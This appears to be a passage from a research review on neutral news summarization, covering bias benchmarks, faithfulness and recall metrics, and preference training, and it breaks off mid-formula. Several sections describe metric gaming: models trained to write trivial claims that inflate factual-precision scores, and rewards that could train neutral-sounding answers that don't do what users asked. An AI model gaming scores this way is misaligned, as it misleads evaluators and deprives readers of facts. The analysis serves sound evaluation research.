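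For this reason the benchmark also reports ROUGE recall, and by that measure, making summaries more neutral did not seem to remove information. A standard news summarizer had an arousal score of 3.32 and a recall of 35.6%. The NeuS model, which learned to write a neutral headline before the summary, had an arousal score of 2.53 and a recall of 36.1%. But it scored 46% on an automatic test of faithfulness, against 58.5% for a similar model without the headline step.

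The team also checked the arousal score against human judgment. In 80% of the 50 pairs of summaries tested, most annotators called the higher-scoring summary more biased. This is decent support for using the score to measure slant, but the team did not ask annotators which summary had left something out.

### Better summaries with an event graph

More recent work suggests that a system can improve on both counts. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, used the same benchmark but gave the language model a map of the events in the three articles. Their software finds the words that report events, such as "blocked" or "denied", and works out which event came first, which caused which, and which are part of a larger one. It also links mentions of the same event in different articles and marks the events that a writer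 judges morally. The model receives this map both as a written table and as a learned list of numbers.

The map helps the model separate the core of a story, which all the articles report, from details that one side chose to add. With Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, the map cut the arousal score from 2.81 to 2.46 and raised the ROUGE-1 score from 42.3 to 45.1. Two human annotators rated summaries of 50 events on a scale where 100 is best.

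| System | Neutral wording | Kept the important content |
|---|---|---|
| NeuS | 85.9 | 68.4 |
| Llama 2 | 83.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama 2 with event map | 91.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4 | 80.8 | 97.4 |

GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, kept the most content and had the least neutral wording. This comparison can't establish that neutral wording causes a summary to lose content, because Lei and Huang trained the other systems on AllSides' neutral summaries but asked GPT-4 only to summarize the text. When they had GPT-4 map out the events before writing, its arousal score fell from 5.34 to 3.60 and its ROUGE-1 score barely changed. The annotators did not rate those summaries.

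The annotators' ratings cast doubt on ROUGE as a check for lost facts. GPT-4 scored 42.4 on ROUGE and Llama 2 with the event map scored 45.1, although the annotators found that GPT-4 had kept more of the important information. Lei and Huang attribute this to ROUGE comparing a summary with the expert's wording, while the annotators compared it with the articles.

Even the paper's showcase example, about the 2017 court fight over President Trump's travel ban, loses information. Without the map, Llama 2's output omitted the main news, that a court had refused to reinstate the ban, but included the fact that the order "barred immigration from seven countries". With the map, the output included the refusal and its arousal score dropped from 3.31 to 1.96, but it omitted the seven countries, so a reader would not learn whom the ban had kept out.

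### When neutrality has to cost information

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when requiring a neutral tone must destroy information.

Suppose every event is equally likely to be severe or minor, and let S be its severity. Learning S gives a reader one bit of information. Suppose also that journalists write charged articles about 90% of severe events and 10% of minor ones, and let A be the article's tone. A summarizer reads the article and writes a summary, Y.

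Someone then demands that the summaries be so neutral that no reader could tell from one whether the original article was charged. In statistical terms, Y must be independent of A. Let I(S;Y) be the number of bits that the summary gives a reader about severity, and let H(S|A) be the uncertainty about severity that remains once you know the article's tone. Then:

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S,A;Y) = I(A;Y) + I(S;Y|A)

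I(A;Y) = 0, so I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;Y|A) ≤ H(S|A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

The first line holds because a summary gives at least as much information about severity and tone together as about severity alone. In the second line, the term for tone is zero because the summary is independent of tone, and the remaining term can't exceed the uncertainty about severity once tone is known. So the summary can keep at most 0.47 of the one bit about severity.

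The actual loss in this example is larger. Suppose charged articles cover 50 of 100 events, 45 severe and 5 minor, and calm articles cover the other 50, 5 severe and 45 minor. To hide the tone, the summarizer must use each wording equally often for charged and calm articles. Only 5 calm articles are about severe events, so if it never mislabels an event, it can write "severe" for those 5 and only 5 of the charged ones. By the same reasoning, it can write "minor" only 10 times. The other 80 events, half of them severe, need wording that fits both kinds, such as "an incident". The summaries therefore convey an average of 0.2 bits about severity per event, and no other method that hides the tone can convey more.

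The more closely an article's tone follows the severity of the event, the more information hiding the tone removes. Hiding it would remove nothing if journalists wrote charged articles at random, but would hide severity completely if they wrote them for every severe event and no minor one.

But a neutral tone doesn't require losing this information, since it rules out only the writer's own feelings. A summarizer could calmly write "police shot a man dead" for a severe event and "police gave a man a parking ticket" for a minor one, and the reader would get the full bit. Because people tend to write angrily about shootings, the reader could then guess the original article's tone correctly 90% of the time. That breaks the rule of independence, even though nobody would call the summary biased.

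Neutral wording need not lose information if the article gives the facts. If the article reports only "a horrific incident", then "horrific" is the reader's only clue to how bad it was, and a neutral writer has no facts to replace it with. When the article does give the facts, the loss comes from scoring neutrality by how negative the content sounds. Plain descriptions of severe events sound negative, so if every summary must sound equally mild, writers have to describe severe events vaguely. NeuS partly protects against this by exempting words that the expert used.

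### Asking for reviews without a verdict

In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024) gave language models almost exactly this impossible task. The models had to remove an unwanted variable from text so that it couldn't distort later analysis. The team defined success as statistical independence between the rewritten text and that variable. Because an empty text would also meet this definition, they wanted the rewriting to preserve everything else.

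In one experiment, a model rewrote 2,000 Amazon reviews, about half of them positive, to remove sentiment. The prompt told the model it was "very important that one cannot tell" whether a review was positive or negative, and to keep all other information. In the most effective version, the model first listed the parts of the review that revealed sentiment and then rewrote the review without them.

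To measure the results, the team trained one classifier to predict each review's sentiment and another to predict its product category, such as books or cameras. Random guessing would get the sentiment right about half the time.

| Reviews | Sentiment guessed correctly | Product category guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.5% | 94.6% |
| Rewritten by Mistral 7B, a small open model | 84.1% | 95.3% |
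| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 75.7% | 94.5% |
| Rewritten by people (152 reviews) | 80.0% | 84.2% |

GPT-4 and the three people left plenty of clues to the reviews' sentiment. The human figures are imprecise because the sample was small, but the team reasonably inferred from this shared difficulty that sentiment and content may not be fully separable in such reviews. A mathematical method that edits a numerical representation of the review, instead of its words, cut the accuracy of sentiment guesses to 52.4% without making category guesses less accurate. However, it produces no readable text, and the team warned that such representations may not correspond to any real text.

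The category scores suggest that GPT-4 preserved the rest of the content almost perfectly, but they are a very weak test, as the team's own example shows. A customer complained that internet security software "slowed my computer", made windows very hard to close and caused trouble logging off. GPT-4 wrote that the customer had observed "changes in my computer's performance and behavior when disconnecting from the internet". This is still easy to classify as a software review, but someone deciding whether to buy the product can no longer tell whether the computer got slower or faster, which was the most useful fact in the review.

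GPT-4 was following instructions here. The prompt had forbidden it to reveal what the customer thought of the product, and "It slowed my computer" does reveal that, even though it reports what happened. The examples in the prompt also made such cuts more likely. One, which showed how to find sentiment in a review of a craft book, listed "the diagrams are too small", a complaint anyone with a copy could check. The study didn't include a prompt that asked GPT-4 to remove the customer's feelings but keep every reported fault, which would have been a fairer test of neutral tone.

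### What more abstract wording buys

Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing the Narrative*, came closer to that comparison with crime news. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite biased paragraphs from five American news outlets under three prompts. The mildest prompt targeted the journalist's own biased language. The next also had the model paraphrase biased remarks in quotations without the offending words. The strictest added an emphasis on neutral and abstract language in place of emotionally charged phrases.

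The team then asked human annotators, and GPT-4o mini itself, whether any bias was left. The table shows the results for the paragraphs that were extremely biased at first, and the annotators' ratings of how similar all the rewritten paragraphs were to the originals.

| Prompt | No bias left, according to people | No bias left, according to GPT-4o mini | Similarity to the original, according to people (−2 to 2) |
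|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's own language | 32.1% | 74.4% | 0.63 |
| Quotations as well | 44.2% | 72.0% | 0.71 |
| Quotations, with abstract wording | 44.8% | 86.4% | 0.64 |

Covering quotations changed human annotators' judgments. Also asking for abstract wording barely changed them, but it raised the model's score by 14 points, while automatically measured similarity fell from 0.84 to 0.80. A developer who relied on the model as judge would therefore choose the strictest prompt and get vaguer paragraphs that readers found about as biased. However, the differences in similarity are small, and the study didn't check which facts were kept.

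Removing biased language from quotations can also remove facts. If a suspect or a police officer says something racist, that remark can be the most important fact in the story. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that such language need not reflect any choice by the journalist, but they removed it anyway because they had in mind readers who want to avoid biased language of every kind. Serving those readers is reasonable, but it goes well beyond making the tone neutral.

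### What disappears along with angry posts

A summarizer can also change the content by skipping the angriest parts of its source, even if it rewords nothing. The closest large-scale evidence comes from *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2026), which used 5 million American political tweets to study how deleting toxic posts affects political discussion. A widely used Google tool gave each tweet a toxicity score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of people who would call it toxic.

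Researchers measured the effect of deletion by using a language model to turn each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, so that tweets with similar meanings got similar lists. They then compared the average and spread of these lists before and after removing tweets. Deleting tweets at random made no difference. Deleting those with toxicity scores above 0.8, about 3% of the total, had about the same effect as deleting 4 randomly chosen topics out of 67, which removed twice as many tweets.

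Nearly all of the shift, 96%, was a loss of variety in the remaining discussion. Apart from insults aimed at politicians, the topics that lost the largest share of their tweets included racism, Trump and the Black Lives Matter movement.

Habibi and colleagues tested whether the measure was only detecting the loss of swear words. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the toxic tweets in civil language, then measured the effect of deleting the rewritten versions. The shift was somewhat smaller but still substantial, so much of what disappeared was subject matter. People discuss some subjects more angrily than others, so a filter for anger will remove more of the text about those subjects even if it ignores topic. A summarizer that avoided heated passages would probably do the same, although the study didn't test one.

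Rewriting the toxic tweets lowered their average toxicity from 0.71 to 0.26 and shifted the discussion less than deleting them did. This advantage was small for the most toxic tweets, many of which contained little besides insults, and grew as the researchers included milder ones. It also varied by topic and was generally larger where toxic language was less common.

The rewritten tweets had an average similarity to the originals of 0.97 out of 1 on the study's automatic measure, but some of the published examples lost important information. One tweet accused the prophet Muhammad of specific crimes. In the rewritten version, he "has been described in various ways, including controversial ones". Another tweet mocked the Auschwitz museum and ended with an obscenity about Jews, which GPT-4o mini replaced with "I have strong feelings about this topic." A platform might be happy with either result,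 since its aim is to keep abuse off the site. But anyone who relied on the rewritten tweets to learn what people were posting would not know that the second tweet expressed hatred of Jews.

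## Why faithfulness scores miss softened wording

Developers check summaries mostly with automated scores, nearly all of which measure precision, recall or a mixture of the two. Precision is the share of a summary's claims that the source supports, and recall is the share of the source's important facts that the summary keeps. A euphemism usually lowers recall without changing precision, so faithfulness scores, which measure precision, tend to miss it.

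### How the scores work

ROUGE, the word-overlap score from the neutral-news benchmarks, mainly measures recall against a reference summary, which a person has usually written.

Suppose the reference is a plain account of a shooting, "Police officers shot dead an unarmed man as he ran away." The euphemistic version, "A man died after an officer-involved incident", contains only 2 of those 11 words, "an" and "man", so its ROUGE score is 18%. The score is low because ROUGE measures shared wording, not factual accuracy. If "unarmed" becomes "armed", the plain sentence still scores 91%. "Gunfire from patrolmen killed a fleeing male who had no weapon" is clumsy but accurate, and it scores zero. As *FEQA* (2020) puts it, matching the reference's content well does not imply faithfulness.

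Entailment checks compare the summary with the source instead of with a reference summary. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A model trained on labelled sentence pairs estimates the probability of entailment. The widely used SummaC score, described in *Evaluating Document Simplification* (2024), compares every source sentence with every summary sentence. In its simplest form, it takes the best match for each summary sentence and averages them. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of 1,800 AI summaries of clinical trials, similarly tested each summary sentence against the trial record. Its faithfulness score was the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5.

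The company Vectara ranks language models by how often they make things up. Its classifier, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything under 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The ranking also lists how often each model declined to summarize and how long its summaries were, but neither figure shows whether the summaries kept the important facts.

Another approach is to split the text into short claims and check each one. The best-known score of this type, FActScore, is the percentage of claims that a trusted source supports. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark whose second version appeared in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), is stricter. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge whether the source document supports every claim in a response, and the response fails if even one claim is unsupported.

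The same method measures recall if the claims come from the source. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) extracts claims from a news article and calculates completeness, the share of those claims that the summary supports. MSumBench, a benchmark used in *DUALVIEW* (2026), defines completeness as the share of the source's key facts that at least one summary sentence covers.

Question answering can also run in both directions. In *QuestEval*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) had one program write questions and another answer them. For precision, the questions come from the summary, and the score is high if the source gives the same answers. For recall, the questions come from the source, and the program estimates whether the summary contains an answer at all:

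Recall = Σ W(q) × P(the summary answers q) / Σ W(q)

W(q) is the estimated importance of question q. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. QAFactEval, a later and more widely used score, keeps only precision. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) included QAFactEval and SummaC among its quality scores.

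| Kind of score | Examples | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | ROUGE | Mainly recall, but of a reference summary's words |
| Entailment | SummaC, HHEM | Precision |
| Checking the summary's claims | FActScore, FACTS Grounding | Precision |
| Checking the source's claims | MSumBench completeness | Recall |
| Questions from the summary | QAFactEval | Precision |
| Questions from both texts | QuestEval | Both |

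All of these except QuestEval appear in research or public rankings from 2025 or 2026.

### Why a euphemism passes

Consider four sentences:

1. Police officers shot dead an unarmed man as he ran away.
2. Police officers shot a man dead.
3. Somebody killed a man.
4. A man died.

Each sentence follows from the one before it, so a source containing the first supports all four. A vaguer statement usually follows from a precise one, so even a perfect entailment check would pass both the vaguest sentence here and the most precise one.

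Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, puts this in terms of sets. Let F(T) be the facts that a text T expresses. A source D entails a summary S when F(S) ⊆ F(D), meaning that every fact in the summary is also in the source. For example, a sentence about someone in an orange shirt reaching up entails one that doesn't mention the shirt. In the same notation:

Precision = |F(S) ∩ F(D)| / |F(S)|

Recall = |F(S) ∩ F(D)| / |F(D)|

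If all the summary's facts are in the source, precision is 100% whether there are fifty of them or one.

Vaguer wording also often scores better, because a claim is at least as likely to be true as any claim that implies it. A model that has misread who fired will be wrong if it writes "police shot and killed a man", but not if it writes "a man died". So anyone who picks summaries by precision alone will tend to pick vaguer ones when the model is unreliable about details.

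Researchers noticed early that a text can score well on faithfulness while conveying little information. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) points out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a system could game an entailment score by copying that sentence. It recommends using ROUGE alongside the entailment score. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that claim checking can be gamed too. Models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements easily exceeded 80% factual precision without conveying any substantial knowledge. A biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times could earn a perfect score.

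The proposed remedy discards repeated claims and gives a claim less weight the more predictable it is. This keeps claims like "Biden is a human" from inflating the score. It does little about the summary of the shooting, because "a man died" is informative. The method also still takes its claims only from the summary, so it doesn't check whether "unarmed" was left out.

The FACTS benchmark has a different safeguard. It marks responses that barely address the request as ineligible and counts them as failures, even if they are fully supported. For example, one request was for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a report. The response that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too" is supported but nearly useless, so it fails. In the benchmark's first version, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), this rule lowered scores by only 1% to 5%, although Gemini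 1.5 Flash lost first place as a result. A softened summary such as "A man died after an officer-involved incident" might well pass, because it does address a request to summarize what happened.

Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) come closest to a direct test in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* They had small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rewrite 2,000 news articles as summaries and as short stories told by an assigned narrator. Other models then looked for distortions of responsibility, such as agent deletion ("The army burned the village" becoming "the village burned") and cause and effect rewritten as a mere sequence of events.

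Of 1,445 stories about harmful events, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the source article. At least one judge still found a distortion of responsibility in 34% of those 562. In one case, the article reported that a man had allegedly raped his former partner, but the story said a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". That sentence is in the active voice and doesn't contradict the article, but its subject is the conversation rather than the man. The 34% figure is probably too high, since both judges agreed on a distortion in only 27 of the 562, about 5%.

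Both judges found such a distortion in only 0.4% of the summaries, against 6.4% of stories, and the summaries contained slightly fewer agentless passives than the original articles. This is evidence against the idea that models routinely delete the agent when they summarize news. But these summaries were long, averaging 304 words with a target of 55% of the article's length, which left plenty of room to name the killer. Park and colleagues also told the judges not to flag "lexical generalization", the replacement of a specific word with a broader one, so they presumably would not have counted a change from "shooting" to "incident".

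### Euphemisms that a check should catch

A good entailment check should still reject a euphemism that implies something false, because it adds a claim the source doesn't support. If the source reports that a company fired its director, "the director stepped down" suggests that she chose to go. If only the police fired shots, "he died in an exchange of gunfire" is untrue.

When a sentence is negated, replacing a specific word with a vaguer one can make the claim stronger. Suppose an inquiry did not find that an officer had committed murder. A summarizer that avoids the harsh word might write that the inquiry "did not find that the officer had done anything wrong". The source doesn't entail this, because an inquiry that didn't find murder may still have found other wrongdoing.

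Hedges are harder to classify. If officers shot a man, it is also logically true that they may have shot him. But ordinary readers take "may" to mean that the writer isn't sure. Whether a program flags the hedge depends on how the people who labelled its training sentences understood such words.

A summary can also mislead even when each of its sentences passes a faithfulness check. Imagine a source that reports that police shot a man dead and, much further down, that he had taken drugs. The summary reads, "The man had taken drugs. He died at the scene." Both sentences are true, but together they suggest an overdose. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) discusses this type of problem and says that checks that look at one sentence at a time probably can't detect errors that arise between sentences.

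Finally, real classifiers make mistakes. One might reject "officer-involved incident" because the phrase looks unlike anything in the source. That would penalize the euphemism by luck, and the same classifier might reject an accurate paraphrase.

### Scoring the three versions

Suppose the source of the shooting story contains five facts: a man died, he was shot, police shot him, he was unarmed, and he was running away. The plain version keeps all five. The euphemistic version makes two claims, that a man died and that an officer was involved in an incident beforehand. The source supports both claims, but only the death is one of the five facts.

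The charged version, "Trigger-happy cops gunned down a helpless man as he fled", keeps four facts from the source. It loses the fact that the man was unarmed, because "helpless" means something different. It also adds two unsupported claims, "trigger-happy" and "helpless", so the source supports four of its six claims.

The neutrality scores below are invented. They illustrate a classifier that, like many, mislabels bad news as a negative attitude and so gives the plain version a poor score.

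| | Charged | Plain | Euphemistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| Neutrality (invented) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Precision + neutrality | 0.77 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Precision + neutrality + recall | 1.57 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

A developer who adds the precision and neutrality scores will choose the euphemistic version over the plain one, 1.9 to 1.4. The insults in the charged version lower its precision, but the other two versions have equal precision, so their neutrality scores determine which ranks higher. With recall added, the plain version wins, 2.4 to 2.1.

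That reversal depends on how the scores are weighted. If recall counts for half as much as the other two scores, the euphemism scores higher again, by 2.0 to 1.9. Multiplying the scores is safer because a very low recall then makes the whole product low. The euphemism gets 0.18 and the plain version gets 0.40. The NEUTRAL score for news articles multiplies recall and neutrality for much the same reason.

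The result also depends on how specific the listed facts are. If a program extracted only two broad claims from the source, that a man died and that police were involved, the euphemism would have perfect recall and would win by 2.9 to 2.4. This can happen with real extractors. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* reports that Gemma-27b found an average of about 14 claims per article where GPT-4o found 22, and warns that fewer, broader claims may produce higher completeness scores for the same summary.

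### Measuring what is missing

An entailment check has to test whether the summary entails each fact in the source (recall), not just whether the source entails the summary (precision), to catch a euphemism. If the source says police shot and killed a man, "A man died after an officer-involved incident" passes the precision check but fails the recall check, because it does not entail that police shot anyone.

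In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) built a measure that works this way and another based on questions and answers. For a third, they gave a language model the source texts and the response and asked it what was missing. This simpler method was surprisingly effective, though less robust and less detailed than the other two. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) also uses a language model as the judge, and instructs it to give top marks for informativeness only if the summary omits nothing "that would change the reader's understanding".

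The main difficulty is that only some omissions matter. Adeola trained a model to treat two texts as similar only if they contained the same facts, with none missing. On a standard set of 1,600 news summaries, the correlation between the model's scores and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 before the training to 0.02 after it, apparently because the model penalized good summaries for omitting facts, as any summary must.

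Counting facts without weighing their importance doesn't work either. Dejl and colleagues explain that one earlier recall measure divides the number of supported facts in a response by a target number, K, and caps the result at 100%. With K set to 5, a report could reach full recall by giving the date, the time, the street, the man's age and his death, without mentioning the police. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) argues for weighting claims by importance.

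Scialom and colleagues trained the question weights on summaries written by news editors, treating a question as important if the editor's summary answered it. If editors habitually leave out who fired the shots, a program trained on their summaries will rate that fact as unimportant. QuestEval's recall score also gives credit for any answer, precise or not. The euphemistic summary answers "How did the man die?" with "after an officer-involved incident", and the program might well accept that.

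Software is poor at detecting a missing fact, even when someone has already chosen which fact to look for. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) made 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed only in whether they kept a particular fact. The best existing method they tested, an entailment check, scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

Their own method alters the fact in the source and observes how a language model reacts:

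Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that the model gives to each piece of the summary S, X is the original source, and X′ is the source with one fact changed. In the shooting example, the method would change "unarmed" to "armed" in the source. A summary containing "unarmed" should then become much less probable, while one that never mentioned weapons should hardly be affected. Averaged over several such changes, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the model. But the summary's probability also changed when Karkehabadi and colleagues only rephrased the fact. Correcting for this lowered the score for single changes to about 0.6, so much of the signal came from wording rather than meaning.

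A narrower test would be more practical for detecting softening. For each harmful event in the source, an evaluator could record who acted, what they did, and how severe the outcome was, then check whether the summary entails each answer. "A man was shot dead" would pass on the act and the outcome but fail on the agent. The euphemistic version would pass only on the outcome. Park and colleagues' test covers the agent and the link between cause and effect, but it doesn't penalize replacing a specific description of an act with a vague one. The evaluator would still need separate entries for facts that bear on blame, such as "unarmed".

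### Asking a model to keep the moral language

Liscio and colleagues asked models to preserve a writer's moral framing, meaning language that presents actions as right or wrong, including language the writer quotes. They used 400 news articles in which people had marked the morally charged words, and set 60 aside for testing. Three models summarized each article in up to 200 words, under five prompts. One was a plain request for a summary, and another was a request for a summary "preserving the moral framing that the author gave to it". The other three added a list of words to keep, which came from the model itself, the human annotators or a trained classifier.

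The human evaluation used Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta. In the crowd study, 62 people highlighted the passages they considered morally framed, then rated how well each summary preserved them. Eight media researchers separately rated the summaries of 24 articles.

| Prompt | QAFactEval | Charged words kept | Crowd rating (1–5) | Expert rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 3.76 | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
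| Keep the moral framing | 3.45 | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| Model's own word list | 3.77 | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Annotators' word list | 3.72 | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| Classifier's word list | 3.70 | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 |

The ordinary summary and the classifier-guided one had almost equal QAFactEval scores, at 3.76 and 3.70, but the experts' ratings of them differed by more than a point on a five-point scale. Across articles, the automatic scores did not correlate significantly with the crowd's ratings under any prompt. A developer who looked only at faithfulness scores would have had no reason to prefer the summaries that people thought were closer to the original.

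The crowd's preference was much weaker, at a quarter of a point. The guided summaries were also about 20 words longer, although length did not predict the ratings within any one prompt.

The ordinary summaries lost reported speech, among other things. Quotations made up 9% of the articles' text but contained 16% of the morally charged words. The articles averaged 4.3 quotations each, the ordinary summaries 1.2, and the classifier-guided summaries 3.4. In the study's opening example, environmental groups condemn an American climate plan in strong terms, and a neutral summary might report only that they "criticized" it. That statement is true and follows from the source, but it would be equally true if the groups had asked for a small amendment.

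The study's raters, however, judged whether framing survived, not whether facts did, and a summary can lose a writer's indignation without losing any facts. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) has the same ambiguity. GPT-4o had to classify whether an article portrayed a person as a protagonist, an antagonist or an innocent. It was right 93% of the time from the full text, 95% from summaries written to preserve the framing, and 69% from neutral summaries. The neutral summaries probably left out some information about what the person did, but some of what they left out was only the writer's opinion of the person, which a neutral summary is supposed to omit.

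### A benchmark for framing

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often summaries frame the news. Their benchmark contains 15,499 summaries of BBC articles from 27 systems, most of them one sentence long. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, for example by using evaluative wording, assigning responsibility, or selectively emphasizing and omitting facts. Experts labelled 320 of the summaries as a check and agreed with the vote reasonably well.

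The team used the expert labels to correct the totals. Experts judged 77.8% of the summaries that the models had labelled "framed" to be framed, and 16.3% of the rest. Each summary labelled "framed" therefore counts as 0.778 of a framed summary, and each of the others counts as 0.163. A system with half its summaries in each group gets a framing rate of 47%.

Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often had higher rates than the BBC's own summaries. In political news, nearly all of them exceeded the human rate of about 53%. This suggests that AI summaries are not always calmer, though the systems date from 2024 or earlier, and the comparison is with human summaries, not the articles themselves.

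Charged wording can lose facts as easily as calm wording. In one example, the BBC's summary reported that "Donkey, water buffalo and goat meat" had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. The system's version described "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals", which is more dramatic but much vaguer, because the description fits most meat products.

The benchmark has a serious weakness as a test for softening. Under its definition, a summary that assigns responsibility, such as "Police officers shot dead an unarmed man", can count as framed. "A man died after an officer-involved incident" might count as unframed, or as framed by omission if the judge knew what was missing. A developer who tried to minimize the framing rate could therefore end up deleting mentions of who acted. Pastorino and Moosavi warn against reading too much into low rates, because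 small, weak models often scored low by writing summaries too poor to frame anything.

### Does keeping the framing keep the slant?

Preserving framing can also preserve bias. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce stereotypes and polarizing narratives, and suggest showing readers a neutralized summary next to the faithful one. Their experts also found that some summaries added moral language to neutral passages, such as calling a development "a blow for the Trump campaign" when the article had not. When the model had chosen its own list of words, 23% of the experts' comments on the summaries were about such additions, compared with 2% when the list came from the classifier.

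But a summary can report charged words without adopting them if it names the speaker. Suppose the charged version of the shooting came from a newspaper column. A summarizer could write, "The columnist, who calls the officers trigger-happy, reports that police shot dead an unarmed man as he ran away." "Trigger-happy" was unsupported as a description of the officers, but the columnist did use the word, so precision returns to 100%. The reader also learns that the columnist is angry. The summary is neutral because its own wording expresses no view of the police, though a crude sentiment score would probably still rate it as less neutral.

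Attribution takes up space, and models don't reliably include it. Park and colleagues found that summaries commonly dropped the source of a contested claim, more so than stories did. Attribution also doesn't help when the slant lies in the choice of facts. If the columnist never mentions that the man had fired at the officers a minute earlier, attribution in the summary won't supply that fact.

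## How preference training can make summaries neutral

A reward that doesn't penalize missing facts is worse than a faithfulness score with the same gap, because the score only misleads its readers, while training changes the model to increase the reward. Whether this makes summaries flatter in tone depends on what developers reward, and some have published their goals.

### What developers ask for

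Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives the most detailed account. The company wants Claude to use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones where possible, to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, and to present several perspectives where people disagree about the facts or the morals. It pursues this partly through character training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers that closely match a written description of a trait. One such trait is trying to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and another is not producing rhetoric that could "sow division".

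A model can hide a political leaning without omitting facts, since the leaning is not part of the subject. But people also guess at a writer's politics from the facts in a text. Some readers would take "The Republican governor accepted bribes" as a sign of a liberal writer, and a model could look more neutral to them by writing that the governor "faced ethics questions". Anthropic's list of goals also includes accuracy and comprehensiveness, which discourages such euphemism, though the company gives no weights for the goals.

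Anthropic tested the result with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair took opposite political sides on the same topic, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94%, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

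The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded a sample of the answers, it sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Such an answer might only acknowledge that the issue is complex and that people have different perspectives. Claude marked those pairs down. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, but a developer who used GPT-5's grades as a reward would sometimes train a model to give neutral-sounding answers that don't do what the user asked, on political topics and others.

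The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to avoid subjective terms on sensitive or controversial topics, except when quoting or citing a source. It also forbade them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, and counted "concealment of relevant facts" as steering. That rule would clearly cover a model that hid a police killing to protect the police, but it may not cover a euphemism used without an agenda.

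The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 29 October 2026, keeps objectivity as the default but lets the model take a side when asked, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also dropped most of the rules on style. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so the document is better evidence of what the company wants than of how its models write.

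American developers also have a commercial reason to aim for neutrality, because a July 2025 executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

All of this evidence concerns political and controversial topics, not summaries of violence or abuse. It shows that developers deliberately train for neutral wording in one area, but not that the neutral wording carries over to a report of a stabbing.

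### The formula behind the training

Preference training usually begins with a model that has already learned to summarize by imitating examples, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RLHF then looks for the model that maximizes

J = E[R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Here x is an article and y is a summary of it. R is the reward model's score for the summary, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes it, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model does. E is the average over articles and the summaries that the model in training writes.

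The part after the minus sign is the KL penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from where it started, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because reward models are imperfect, and a model trained on reward alone tends to produce strange text that scores well.

The best model under this objective has a simple form:

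π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, solve the formula for R and put the result into J. For any one article, this gives

J = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*.

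Training multiplies the starting probability of each summary by exp(R/β) and then rescales. A wording that the starting model rarely used stays rare unless its reward is well above that of the alternatives. As β grows, the multiplier gets closer to 1 and the trained model gets closer to the starting model.

DPO has the same target. For pairs of summaries in which graders preferred one, y_w, to the other, y_l, it minimizes

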